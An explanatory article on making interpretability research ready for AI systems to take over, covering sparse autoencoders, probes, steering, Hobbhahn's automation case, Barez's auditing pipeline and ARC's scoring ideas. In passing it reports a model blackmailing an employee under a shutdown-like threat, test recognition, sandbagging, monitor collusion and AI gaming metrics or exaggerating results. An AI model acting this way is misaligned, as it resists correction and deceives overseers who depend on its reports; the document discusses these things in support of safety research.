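# Preparing interpretability research so that AI systems can take it over

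## What interpretability research consists of, and what a hand-over would require

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The people who build a language model therefore usually cannot say how it reaches an answer. An explanation would help them spot dangerous reasoning in a deployed system or predict what it will do in untested situations.

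Researchers have mostly done interpretability research by hand, and on models smaller than the leading ones. Some, including the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, want to reorganise it now into precisely stated tasks with automatic scoring, standard tools and shared data, so that AI systems can take over the tasks as they become capable of them. How much of the field would fit into such tasks depends on what the research consists of.

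### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model cuts text into short units called tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers that a network produces while it processes an input are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next, slightly simplified, as

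h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the list of activations after layer ℓ. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Because every layer only adds to the running list, a researcher can split that list into the contributions of individual components.

Researchers first looked for neurons that each stand for one concept, but soon found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In a three-neuron toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". If the three activations are treated as coordinates, each concept is a direction, such as (1, 1, 0) for cat. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in a network's activations, that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues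 also require that turning the feature up or down changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. Many researchers suspect that large models hold far more features than they have neurons, packed into overlapping directions. This superposition hypothesis remains unproven.

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find them, by rewriting each list of activations h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

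encode: z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

reconstruct: ĥ = W_out z

The matrix W_in and the offsets b_in turn the activations into a code z, with one number per dictionary entry. The function σ is typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most entries switched off. Each column of W_out is one dictionary direction, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up the active directions in the strengths that z gives. Training adjusts the matrices to make the following quantity small, on average, over activations from a large body of text:

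‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values of the numbers in z, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Counting the nonzero entries would express the aim better, but a count gives the training algorithm no useful gradient. Researchers also fix the length of each dictionary direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every number in z and lengthening the directions to compensate, without setting any of the numbers to zero.

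The toy network shows the arithmetic, ignoring the fixed lengths. Suppose a sentence about a cat on a chair produces h = (2, 1, 1). An encoder that computes "cat" as half of (neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3), and the other two concepts in the same way, returns 1 for cat, 1 for chair and 0 for bread. Adding the vectors for cat, (1, 1, 0), and chair, (1, 0, 1), gives back (2, 1, 1). A real dictionary has several times as many entries as the activation vector has components. Researchers have published dictionaries for some open models, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2. A published dictionary, often with labels and example texts, is called a feature library.

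A probe starts from the concept instead. The researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, records the activations on both, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. Anthropic used a probe to check whether its Claude Mythos Preview model recognised that it was being tested; according to Astral Codex Ten, the probe detected this between 8% and 17% of the time. A probe can find only concepts that researchers think to look for. It also detects correlation, so it may succeed on activations that the network never uses to produce its output.

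Steering changes a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations. In an Anthropic experiment that the blog describes, Claude faced a shutdown-like threat and had found material it could use to blackmail the employee responsible. Adding a "desperation" direction made blackmail more likely, and adding a "calm" direction made the model more likely to accept the decision. Steering can also expose a wrong guess about what a feature does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in Mythos to curb its reckless actions, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had used those features to recognise what it should avoid.

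A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out a behaviour. To find one, researchers often use patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and watching the output. Suppose the prompts are "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italian run into the French run turns "Paris" into "Rome", that component carries information about which country is meant. Researchers identify the circuit by repeating the test across components and the connections between them. The method can miss parts of a circuit. In this example both answers are cities, so the comparison cannot show which components make the model answer with a city.

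### From choosing a question to using the answer

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Research also needs a stage before these, to choose a question, and a stage after them, to use the answer.

The choice of question affects all the later work. Researchers who look for circuits begin by picking a behaviour and a set of prompts that elicit it. They have tended to pick behaviours that are simple to define, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", and attempts to find circuits for arbitrary behaviours have reportedly been less successful. The choice of prompts matters too. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits matched the model's average performance over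 a whole set of prompts but approximated it poorly on individual ones.

Decomposition means choosing the units of study, which might be neurons, layers or SAE features. Training an SAE is now routine, but it is unclear whether its features are the right units. The field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and SAEs break up a network's activations without describing its weights.

At the description stage, a researcher or language model typically reads the texts on which a component is most active and guesses what they have in common. The guess can depend on the choice of texts. In one experiment with Google's language model BERT, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction when the texts came from different datasets. A full description also covers the component's effects later in the network, which cannot be determined from example texts alone.

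To validate a description, researchers test whether it predicts anything, such as the component's activations on new text or the effect of removing the component. A stricter test uses a network whose workings (the "ground truth") researchers know because they built it, for instance by compiling a short program into its weights. An even stricter test is whether the explanation helps with a practical task more than methods that never look inside the model. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. For example, Astral Codex Ten recounts that an SAE feature researchers took to mean "God" might also activate on vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to the idea.

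In practice, researchers go back and forth between description and validation many times, inventing an experiment for each new guess. Sharkey and colleagues find this loop less formulaic than the earlier steps, and note that papers rarely make it explicit, since they present only the final description. This complicates a hand-over, because the part of the work that relies most on a researcher's intuition is also the least documented.

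In the last stage, developers use the result, perhaps to monitor the model, edit it, or forecast its behaviour. These uses require different depths of understanding. An alarm for suspicious activations can work with a shallow description of a few components, while a guarantee about all inputs would require a nearly complete account of the model.

### What makes a piece of research ready to hand over

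A well-specified subtask is a piece of research with a stated input, a stated output, a list of permitted tools, and a score. The score is a number that measures how good a result is, computed without human judgement of the individual case. When a subtask has all four, a researcher can give it to a colleague, a script or an AI system and compare the results.

The task "Label this feature so that another model can predict where it fires" fits the definition. The input is the feature and texts that strongly activate it. The output is a short description; Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on Python code for reading and writing files. The permitted tools might include the network itself and a search over a fixed collection of texts. To score the description, a second language model uses it to predict the feature's activations on new text, and a program computes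 the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The task "Find out why this model deceives" has none of the four in usable form. The input could be one conversation, a thousand conversations or the whole model. Nobody has specified what an answer should look like (a circuit, a paragraph, an episode in the training data), so no program can grade it. It is also unclear how far back the explanation must go.

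Researchers can still split off parts of the question that can be scored. One is to train a probe that separates deceptive from honest answers, scored by its accuracy on conversations that the probe's builder never saw. Another is to find a steering direction that makes the model deceive less often without damaging its other abilities. But a good detector does not explain why the model deceives. Barez and colleagues point out that after a probe flags deception, researchers need interventions to rule out a false alarm, and then further mechanistic analysis to find the reason for the deception. A model may also have features that recognise deception, in a novel for example, as well as mechanisms that produce it, and Sharkey and colleagues expect that telling the two apart reliably may be hard. Somebody also has to decide which parts to split off and whether the results together answer the original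 question, and there is no score for those decisions.

### Automating a procedure and automating research

In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed. Feature labelling is the standard example, and parts of circuit finding also work this way. The ACDC method, for instance, searches for the components that matter to a behaviour, but people must still define the behaviour and work out what each component does. In research automation, AI also chooses the questions and invents the methods. There is a wide range between the two, where a person sets the question and an agent (a language model that plans, runs code and uses tools over many steps) designs the experiments. Barez and colleagues outline a similar division of labour for interpretability, in which automated methods do the discovery and analysis while human experts set the objectives, audit intermediate results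 and draw the conclusions.

The distinction between pipeline automation and research automation matters because pipeline automation only increases the output of existing procedures. Sharkey and colleagues judged in January 2025 that fully automating the procedures of the time would not give satisfactory explanations of model behaviour. If they were right, handing over only the pipelines would produce many more results of the kind researchers already found unsatisfactory, and people or research automation would still have to develop better methods.

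In late 2026 agents are much stronger at executing research than at originating it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI measured these rates itself, and they cover AI development in general, so they are weak evidence about interpretability. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they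 named behind the two most recent models, while some on pre-training described developing ideas together with an agent. An outside test also suggests that agents are weak at originating research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempt reached 15% of that paper's gains.

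Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about whether to prepare interpretability for a hand-over, because they answer four questions differently. Can they trust the scores, when an agent with thousands of attempts may overfit a score, raising it without improving what it was meant to measure? Which work has no score, and does it include the questions that matter most for safety? Will later AI systems use the tools and feature libraries that people build now, or quickly write better ones? And what other research would people give up to do the preparation?

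## The case for preparing now, piece by piece

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) argues that people should start preparing immediately. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity. The post covers all of AI safety, including computer security and the monitoring of deployed models, so interpretability is only one of his examples.

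He starts from the premise that people will eventually have to automate some safety work. Safety research already gets less attention than research that makes AI more capable, which AI will speed up. People would also struggle to keep superhuman systems safe without help from other AI. Most leading AI companies say they intend to use AI this way, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same strategy, which he calls "AI for AI safety", in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The remaining questions are when to start and what to do first.

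### Why nobody should just ask an AI to "solve alignment"

Hobbhahn sees several flaws in a naive plan where a company builds an AI system that can replace a top researcher, then tells it to solve alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The developers need some reason to believe that the system shares their goals, or they may irreversibly hand a lot of power to one that does not. The instruction to solve alignment is also too abstract to convey much about what they want. And they may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one if they have not already thought hard about how to measure a plan's quality.

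Interpretability is a clear example of the checking problem. Suppose researchers ask an AI system why a model deceives people, and it returns a hundred pages with a circuit diagram. Without an agreed test for whether a circuit is correct, readers can only judge whether the account is plausible, and a system trying to mislead them would make it plausible. If somebody had already built networks whose workings are known, readers could first check whether the system's methods give the right answer on those networks.

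Hobbhahn imagines running many thousands of copies of an AI in parallel, each about as productive as one top researcher. Because each copy would be only about as capable as a human, he hopes people could monitor and control each one separately. His plan depends on whether thousands of copies that can communicate are harder to control than one, but he does not discuss this.

### Why the timing matters

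AI will become useful for some kinds of safety work before others. Hobbhahn expects it to take over much of the technical work on testing and monitoring models before it can help much with threat modelling (working out how a system could cause harm). In research generally, he expects AI to progress from well-specified 30-minute projects to well-specified four-hour ones, then to vaguely specified projects of a day or more, and eventually to months-long projects with ideas as good as a top researcher's. The success rates OpenAI reported in 2026 suggest that agents are somewhere near the four-hour stage.

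If that is right, people who wait for AI that can do everything lose the work that weaker AI could have done, and the next model is less safe than it could have been. But it is hard to forecast the order in which AI will become able to do different kinds of work. In 2026, David Africa tentatively estimated that AI would take over well-specified mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning. One reason was that the best models solved only about half of the problems in the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 98% on the hardest tier.

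Some safety work also depends on other safety work, and Hobbhahn would automate the prerequisites first. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). He therefore wants techniques for measuring this awareness in place before anyone relies on tests of a model's alignment. Anthropic's probe for whether Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested is an interpretability tool of this kind.

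He also thinks that a period of three months to three years may largely determine whether AI turns out very well or very badly. Powerful AI would speed up thinking and coding during that period, but would do much less for physical security, an organisation's habits, or negotiations inside a company over scarce computing power, so people have to start on those early.

Even where AI could speed up the work, researchers need time to build it into their projects. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made a rough estimate of the loss, which supporters of preparation quoted in July 2025. On what he calls a quite optimistic view, safety researchers might get one year with AI that makes them three times as fast and another with AI that makes them ten times as fast. With no losses, those two years would produce 3 + 10 = 13 years of ordinary progress, a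 gain of 11 years. Greenblatt thinks researchers might lose half of that gain to integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular, leaving about 6 extra years.

Preparation can recover only part of the loss. If integration delays caused a third of it, perfect preparation would recover a little under two years of ordinary progress. That is still a lot for some months of work, although all the inputs are guesses. One person who replied to Hobbhahn's post while raising money for an organisation to automate safety research said that setting up the infrastructure could take more than two years. If so, a team that waited until the start of a three-month period would finish setting up long after the period had ended.

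### The three preparations

Hobbhahn wants people to build pipelines into which they can plug a new model on the day it comes out. Coding assistants already work this way, since they improve as soon as the user switches to a better model. His detailed example is trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers have good reason to trust watches another model for bad behaviour. Before a new model arrives, the team prepares

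- tests of whether it would collude with the model it is supposed to watch;
- a way to detect sandbagging;
- tests for serious misalignment;
- procedures that will use the model, such as automated attacks on other systems to find their weaknesses.

On release day, the team checks the new model for sandbagging, checks whether it can be trusted as a monitor, and runs the misalignment tests. A model that can't be trusted as a monitor may still be usable if a smaller, trusted model can monitor it. The team then uses the new model in the prepared procedures.

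For interpretability, he lists three steps that he thinks are repetitive enough to automate once people have settled the conceptual questions: labelling features, combining features into circuits by some recipe, and checking the quality of features, for example by counting how often a label predicts an activation that does not occur or misses one that does. He thinks a language model with some prompting could apply each of the usual quality checks. An interpretability team could then use each new model to relabel an existing dictionary and see on the same day whether the labels had improved.

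This is probably the least controversial part of his proposal. Hobbhahn, who describes his view of interpretability as an outsider's, believes people in the field already expect to automate their pipelines. Sharkey and colleagues doubt whether the existing procedures explain enough, and that doubt applies to these pipelines too.

Second, Hobbhahn asks for a large set of metrics that are hard to game. If automated researchers produce thousands of proposals, people will have little time to understand each one before choosing which to pursue. They will need metrics that distinguish real progress from overfitting and from the AI's attempts to exaggerate its results. Hobbhahn expects choosing among proposals to always be somewhat adversarial, so he wants researchers to set aside time and resources for working out how a model might be gaming a metric, as well as for designing it.

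One reply to the post suggests treating a metric like published software, with a new version number and a public explanation for every change, so that nobody accidentally compares scores from different versions. Several models from different companies would act as judges, and people would check 1–2% of the cases by hand. The maintainers would keep part of the test private and pay anyone who found a way to raise the score without improving the thing it measures. These measures make cheating harder, but they don't help if the metric measures the wrong thing.

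Finally, Hobbhahn wants researchers to write a stock of project proposals specific enough to hand to an AI system. Once AI makes experiments easy to run, choosing the right ones matters more, so he thinks researchers in some fields should spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals instead of running projects. Stockpiling proposals suits research in which many projects can run side by side. It works less well where each result determines the next question, as when interpretability researchers repeatedly guess and test to work out what a component does. His own interpretability examples range from trying different activation functions in an SAE, which he considers easy to hand over, to inventing a new paradigm, which he considers very hard.

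### Whether the case survives better AI

Hobbhahn concedes that AI systems as good as top human researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He says it will be "bitter-lessoned", alluding to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods people design by hand. He wants to prepare anyway to get a head start of at least a few months, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

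The concession does not defeat the argument, because the benefits are supposed to come before AI reaches the level of a top researcher. The argument depends on how long AI can use a tool before it can build one. If a team spends three months building a labelling pipeline, and models can use it well a year before they can write one unaided, the team gains a year of labels. If the same model can do both, the team saves only the hours or days it would have taken the model to write the pipeline. OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, which suggests there is still a gap between running a procedure and building infrastructure. But those are different jobs in a different field, and the gap may close quickly.

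The case for preparing now also depends on how human and AI contributions combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two simplified models, one in which total progress is the sum of what people and AI contribute and one in which it is the product. Suppose that people contribute 1 unit and AI contributes 10, and that preparation raises the human contribution to 1.2. The sum rises from 11 to 11.2, which is less than 2%, while the product rises from 10 to 12, or 20%.

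Whether preparation is additive or multiplicative depends on the kind of preparation. Pipeline code that AI can rewrite is close to additive. A researcher's knowledge of a problem may be closer to multiplicative, since the post suggests that people who work on a problem now will be able to supervise AI on it later, as an academic supervises a graduate student. By this reasoning, metrics and a good understanding of what counts as an answer are worth more than software. Metrics also have an advantage over software because developers who do not yet trust an AI system cannot simply let it write the test they will use to judge it.

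Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, gives another reason why some present work might last. He mostly agrees that safety research on today's models is worth less than research on later ones, but adds that automated researchers may run many of their experiments on weak models because computing power will be scarce. In his example, an experiment takes a million runs of a model, and the AI researcher that sets it up uses compute equal to only a thousand runs. It would then be worth using ten times as much AI effort, equal to 10,000 runs, to find an equally informative version on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute. The total compute would fall from the equivalent of about a million runs to about 20,000. He admits that real trade-offs will be messier.

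If Greenblatt is right, safety researchers might keep using test beds built around models at roughly the 2025 level long after those models stop being impressive. For interpretability, these test beds could include small networks with planted flaws. Greenblatt also raises the possibility that developers will be unable to trust any model much stronger than those of 2025, which would make practice with 2025-level models more valuable. He predicts, however, that trusted models will become much more capable.

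Some preparation is worth doing under either picture because AI cannot shorten it. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, recommends using the time before AI takes over much of AI research for things with inherently long lead times. Hobbhahn gives access to computing power as one example. Written proposals are a less clear case, because they help during the years when AI can execute projects but has few good ideas, and would lose most of their value once its ideas matched those of top researchers.

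Even with that concession, there is a good case for early work on metrics, test beds and arrangements inside companies. The case for elaborate software is weaker, and people should build it only if it takes few resources to build or they can use it straight away.

### A pipeline for domain experts

In January 2026, Fazl Barez proposed a different design in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The design is meant for doctors, lawyers and engineers who know when an AI system has made a mistake in their own field, and who should not need to know anything about activations.

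In one of his examples, a general practitioner asks why a medical AI recommended against surgery. An agent passes the question to an investigator model, a language model that reads the medical AI's activations and answers questions about them. The doctor learns that the patient's age, 72, outweighed strong vital signs, and replies that age should count for less in this case. The agent then chooses a way to change the medical AI's weights permanently, so the correction also applies to later patients.

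Researchers give the medical AI prompts with known properties, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter, and record its activations. They then train the investigator to answer questions from these activations, such as "What persona is the model adopting?" The researchers know which properties the investigator has learned to recognise, but it may miss others that were not in its training data.

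Barez divides the work into eight research questions. Six follow a single request from start to finish, and the other two cover continued monitoring and safety.

| Research question | What the system has to do | Examples of how Barez would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypothesis generation | Propose mechanisms that could explain the output | Whether the true mechanism is on the list, in networks where researchers know it |
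| 2. Localisation | Find the components that caused this particular output | Share of the involved components found, and share of the found components that are involved |
| 3. Hypothesis testing | Construct inputs that separate rival explanations | Whether it recovers a known function |
| 4. Explanation | Put the finding in the expert's terms | Share of errors that experts catch |
| 5. Intervention | Correct the model | Share of held-out cases fixed, and damage to other abilities |
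| 6. Verification | Check the correction and look for side effects | Whether it catches side effects that researchers introduced on purpose |
| 7. Hallucination detection | Flag confident false statements | Accuracy of the warnings |
| 8. Robustness | Try to bring the removed behaviour back | Number of training examples needed to restore it |

The hypothesis-testing stage shows why the order matters. Suppose a neuron activates for the 72-year-old patient. It might respond to old age or to medical risk in general. The system can test this with a young patient who has many risk factors and an old patient who has few. If the neuron responds strongly to the young patient and weakly to the old one, it probably tracks risk, and suppressing it to correct the age bias would also remove legitimate judgements about risk.

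Barez mainly claims that the results of interventions supply the ground truth that interpretability lacks. If changing the components that the system identified fixes the problem, the system identified the right ones. This is a stronger test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, but the wrong components can pass it too. For example, suppressing the risk neuron could make the age bias disappear, and only a good search for side effects would reveal the mistake. In another of his examples, the system adjusts the medical AI's weights until the investigator no longer reports that hair colour influences a decision, and then uses the investigator to check the result. Because the investigator provides both the training signal and the check, the adjustment may have changed only what the investigator can detect. Barez guards against this by also testing the recommendations for a range of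 patients and looking for substitutes, such as a date of birth standing in for age.

The design also depends on the expert being right. In another example, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the medical AI suggests a lung infection. The system reports that the AI neglected jet lag, which Barez treats as the more probable explanation, and steers the model towards it. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, which neither explanation covers. A permanent edit in favour of jet lag could make the model more dangerous for later patients. Barez does list expert error and disagreement among the risks of his approach, along with high computing costs and the chance that a network can still produce the removed behaviour through other pathways.

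This plan makes less use of cheap AI labour than Hobbhahn's, because each correction waits for a human expert. But the system records every correction as a question with its proper answer, and developers could use these records, which better AI would not necessarily replace, to train later models. Barez would also test the whole system on models with planted backdoors, biases and false beliefs. Since researchers know what they planted, they could compute part of the result automatically.

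### What people have built since 2025

So far people have mostly built components. In December 2025 Vincent Huang and colleagues presented Predictive Concept Decoders, which compress a model's activations into 16 active concepts and predict its behaviour from those concepts alone. They trained the system on about 100 million tokens of web text. In the same month Adam Karvonen and colleagues presented Activation Oracles, which they trained on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. Barez regards both as possible parts of his pipeline, but neither corrects the model it reads.

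The most direct response to Hobbhahn came from a mentoring project in which agents tried out SAE variants and ran SAEBench, a set of automated tests for SAEs. In July 2025 the participants published a list of projects that would help agents use interpretability software, each meant to take between a week and three months. The projects included trial versions of guides to software packages and a prepared environment for SAE experiments. At the time, the participants knew of no benchmark that tested agents on interpretability tools, and they suggested making it a priority to build one.

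Their mentor was also raising money for a new organisation, and argued with a sceptic in the replies to Hobbhahn's post over whether it should exist. The sceptic thought that people who want to automate safety research should first try to join a safety team at a large AI company, where they would have the best models and plenty of computing power. The mentor answered that Anthropic already had a team on the problem, but that companies were unlikely to automate outsiders' research agendas. The mentor added that funders could supply several million dollars' worth of additional computing power, and that the models available in 2025 were already good enough to start with, but the infrastructure around them was the bottleneck.

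Barez's complete pipeline was still a proposal in January 2026, and he warned that running it on the largest models might take too much computation for real-time use.

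## The case for one automatically scored objective

Hobbhahn and Barez both divide interpretability into steps and ask for a way to measure success at each one. Their plans depend on people picking the right steps. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 post, proposes an alternative with no prescribed steps, in which researchers define one score for how useful a method is and AI systems search for any method that raises it.

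The post counts any white-box method that does better than black-box methods as interpretability. White-box methods use the network's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. A successful method might find features or circuits, or work in a way nobody has thought of. The plan assumes AI systems about as good as research scientists at a leading AI company, at least on well-defined projects that would take a person a month.

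### Rewarding whatever helps on unseen tasks

The author writes the score, or reward, as

R = E_t [ R_t ( E_x [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

where E_t is the average over tasks and E_x is the average over the inputs in a task. I is the candidate method, a piece of code. It first processes the network once, without any particular task in mind, and stores the result as v, much as researchers train an SAE once and then use its dictionary for many purposes. The method then uses v to answer questions about each input x in a task t. A rule R_t scores the answers on that task, and R is the average score over all the tasks.

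The protocol uses two agents:

1. Researchers collect tasks about a network's behaviour and hold some of them back.
2. The first agent develops a method using only the remaining tasks.
3. The method processes the network once and produces v.
4. The second agent attempts every held-out task twice, once with the method and v and once without them.
5. A program compares the two attempts. The reward rises with the gain in performance and the saving in computation, and training adjusts the first agent to earn more of it.

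Computation matters because the author expects the second agent to be able to solve the held-out tasks without help, so accuracy alone would not show what the method contributed. The reward does not count the computation in step 3, which suits a method that people will reuse many times, but it also would not penalise one that needs an enormous amount of computation to run even once.

The held-out tasks are meant to work like a scientific test, where a theory based on one kind of observation has to predict another kind. The first agent never has access to these tasks, but training uses its score on them, so over thousands of rounds the agent could drift towards methods that happen to suit them. Researchers therefore need a third group of tasks for a final test. The author expects about 25 tasks to be enough for all three groups. With roughly eight in each, one lucky result could noticeably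 change the average.

### Why a narrow probe earns little

Suppose one development task, taken from the author's examples, is to predict the point in a reply at which the model becomes 90% confident of its final answer. The first agent could train a probe to detect confidence, and the probe might work very well, but the held-out tasks test other things.

The numbers below are invented. Without help, the second agent reaches 70% accuracy on each held-out task and uses 100 units of computation. A method scores 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy gained and 1 point for each 10 units of computation saved.

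| Held-out task | With the confidence probe | Points | With a general map of the network | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples in a prompt help the model most? | 70%, 100 units | 0 | 78%, 50 units | 13 |
| How well could the model do with the best possible prompt? | 70%, 100 units | 0 | 74%, 40 units | 10 |
| Which new training examples would improve the model most? | 72%, 90 units | 3 | 76%, 60 units | 10 |
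| Average | | 1 | | 11 |

The probe helps a little with the last task because a model often learns most from examples it is unsure about. The author accepts that a confidence probe could score higher if it worked in many domains, since it would then have identified real structure in the model's activations.

The exchange rate between accuracy and computation affects what the search finds. Suppose a crude shortcut lowers accuracy from 70% to 65% on every task but needs only 10 units of computation. It would score −5 + 9 = 4 points, more than the probe, despite its worse answers. If computational savings counted half as much, it would score −5 + 4.5 = −0.5. The author admits that the reward may work only with a precisely tuned rate, and finding that rate by trial and error could take too many resources.

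### Which tasks qualify

The author sets three conditions for a task. Predicting the answer from the model's behaviour should take a lot of effort, because otherwise a black-box method would do just as well. Checking the answer should take little effort. And interpretability should be able, at least in principle, to speed up the work.

An answer can take a lot of computation to work out but very little to check. For the task about the best possible prompt, researchers could find the true answer by searching through a huge number of prompts. They would run this search once, store the answer, and compare each new method's estimate with it using almost no further computation. The author notes that researchers would still have to guard against statistical overfitting, since they would be testing many methods against the same answers.

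Researchers do not have to confirm all three conditions in advance. A task that is too easy for black-box methods, or that interpretability cannot help with, only slows the search. A program can discard tasks whose answers are hard to check. The tasks also need not concern safety, so researchers can choose them purely for how well they test a method.

The author rules out language models as judges during training because, with enough training, the first agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases and its methods would stop explaining the network. This excludes one of the tasks safety researchers care about most, finding the situations in which a model would behave badly, since recognising bad behaviour usually takes a judge. Researchers could still apply a finished method to this problem and use a judge there, but the author does not know how much they could optimise against the judge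 before the results began to exploit it.

Planted flaws avoid part of the problem. One team could modify a model so that it deliberately underperforms on certain inputs, and a second team would have to correct for this with white-box methods. A program can check the result, as with the backdoors that Barez would plant. But some alignment research consists of defining a concept, such as corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. The author does not expect the plan to work for this kind of research, because nobody can write the metric before doing the research.

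### Scoring the explanation itself

The author also considers a score that measures the quality of an explanation directly. With such a score, researchers might need only one task instead of a varied collection. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, takes this approach.

The approach builds on description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed code. A thousand zeros have a short description because a one-line program can print them, while a thousand random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The minimum description length principle favours the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe both the hypothesis and whatever it fails to predict in the data.

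ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies a similar idea to explanations:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The left-hand part of the sum counts the choices that went into the explanation, in bits. The right-hand part measures how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. A good explanation uses few bits and makes the behaviour much less surprising.

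ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as the result of a coin flip.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
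| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs, which explains the fall from 256 to about 107 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and saves almost exactly as many. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. The final gate outputs "true" if either half does, so the circuit always outputs "true".

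Surprise accounting differs from using description length to choose the simplest model of the data, because it has to explain the circuit as it was built. The simplest program that fits all 256 cases just outputs "true" every time, but that program does not explain why this particular circuit always outputs "true".

A score like this would let researchers compare a circuit with a set of SAE features, or with a method that decomposes weights, in the same units. It also gives a rule for difficult cases, such as a network that has memorised a list of facts. A lookup table is then good enough unless someone finds an explanation with less total surprise. The open-source library candle-mi already contains code for surprise accounting on ARC's AlgoZoo models.

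The result depends on what people treat as unsurprising. In the example, ARC assumes that each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, but a large language model has no such obvious starting point. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that the held-out tasks are more likely to work because they do not depend on a theoretical breakthrough of this kind.

### ARC's newer target

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete test in *Competing with sampling*, which is whether an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate the network's average output as well as running it on random inputs. With N random inputs, the average squared error of the sampling estimate is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that a structural estimate can always match this error in about the time it takes to run the network N times, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

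ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, which would help with rare failures. In a simplified example, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

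ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the algorithm receives an explanation of the network and that explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and limits the explanation to roughly the network's size. Held-out tasks are used for a similar reason. ARC does not expect people to understand the explanation, which may be as incomprehensible as the network itself.

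The principle has led to a public contest, so there is now a small test of automated research on a single score. In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its final layer. AIcrowd gives the score for each network as

score = squared error × max(0.5, computation used / computation allowed)

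Lower scores are better, and halving the computation improves the score as much as halving the error, until the computation falls to half of the allowance. This rule sets the trade-off between computation and error, which the held-out-task design leaves open. The organisers planned $100,000 in prizes, and they rerun each team's final entry on networks that nobody has seen.

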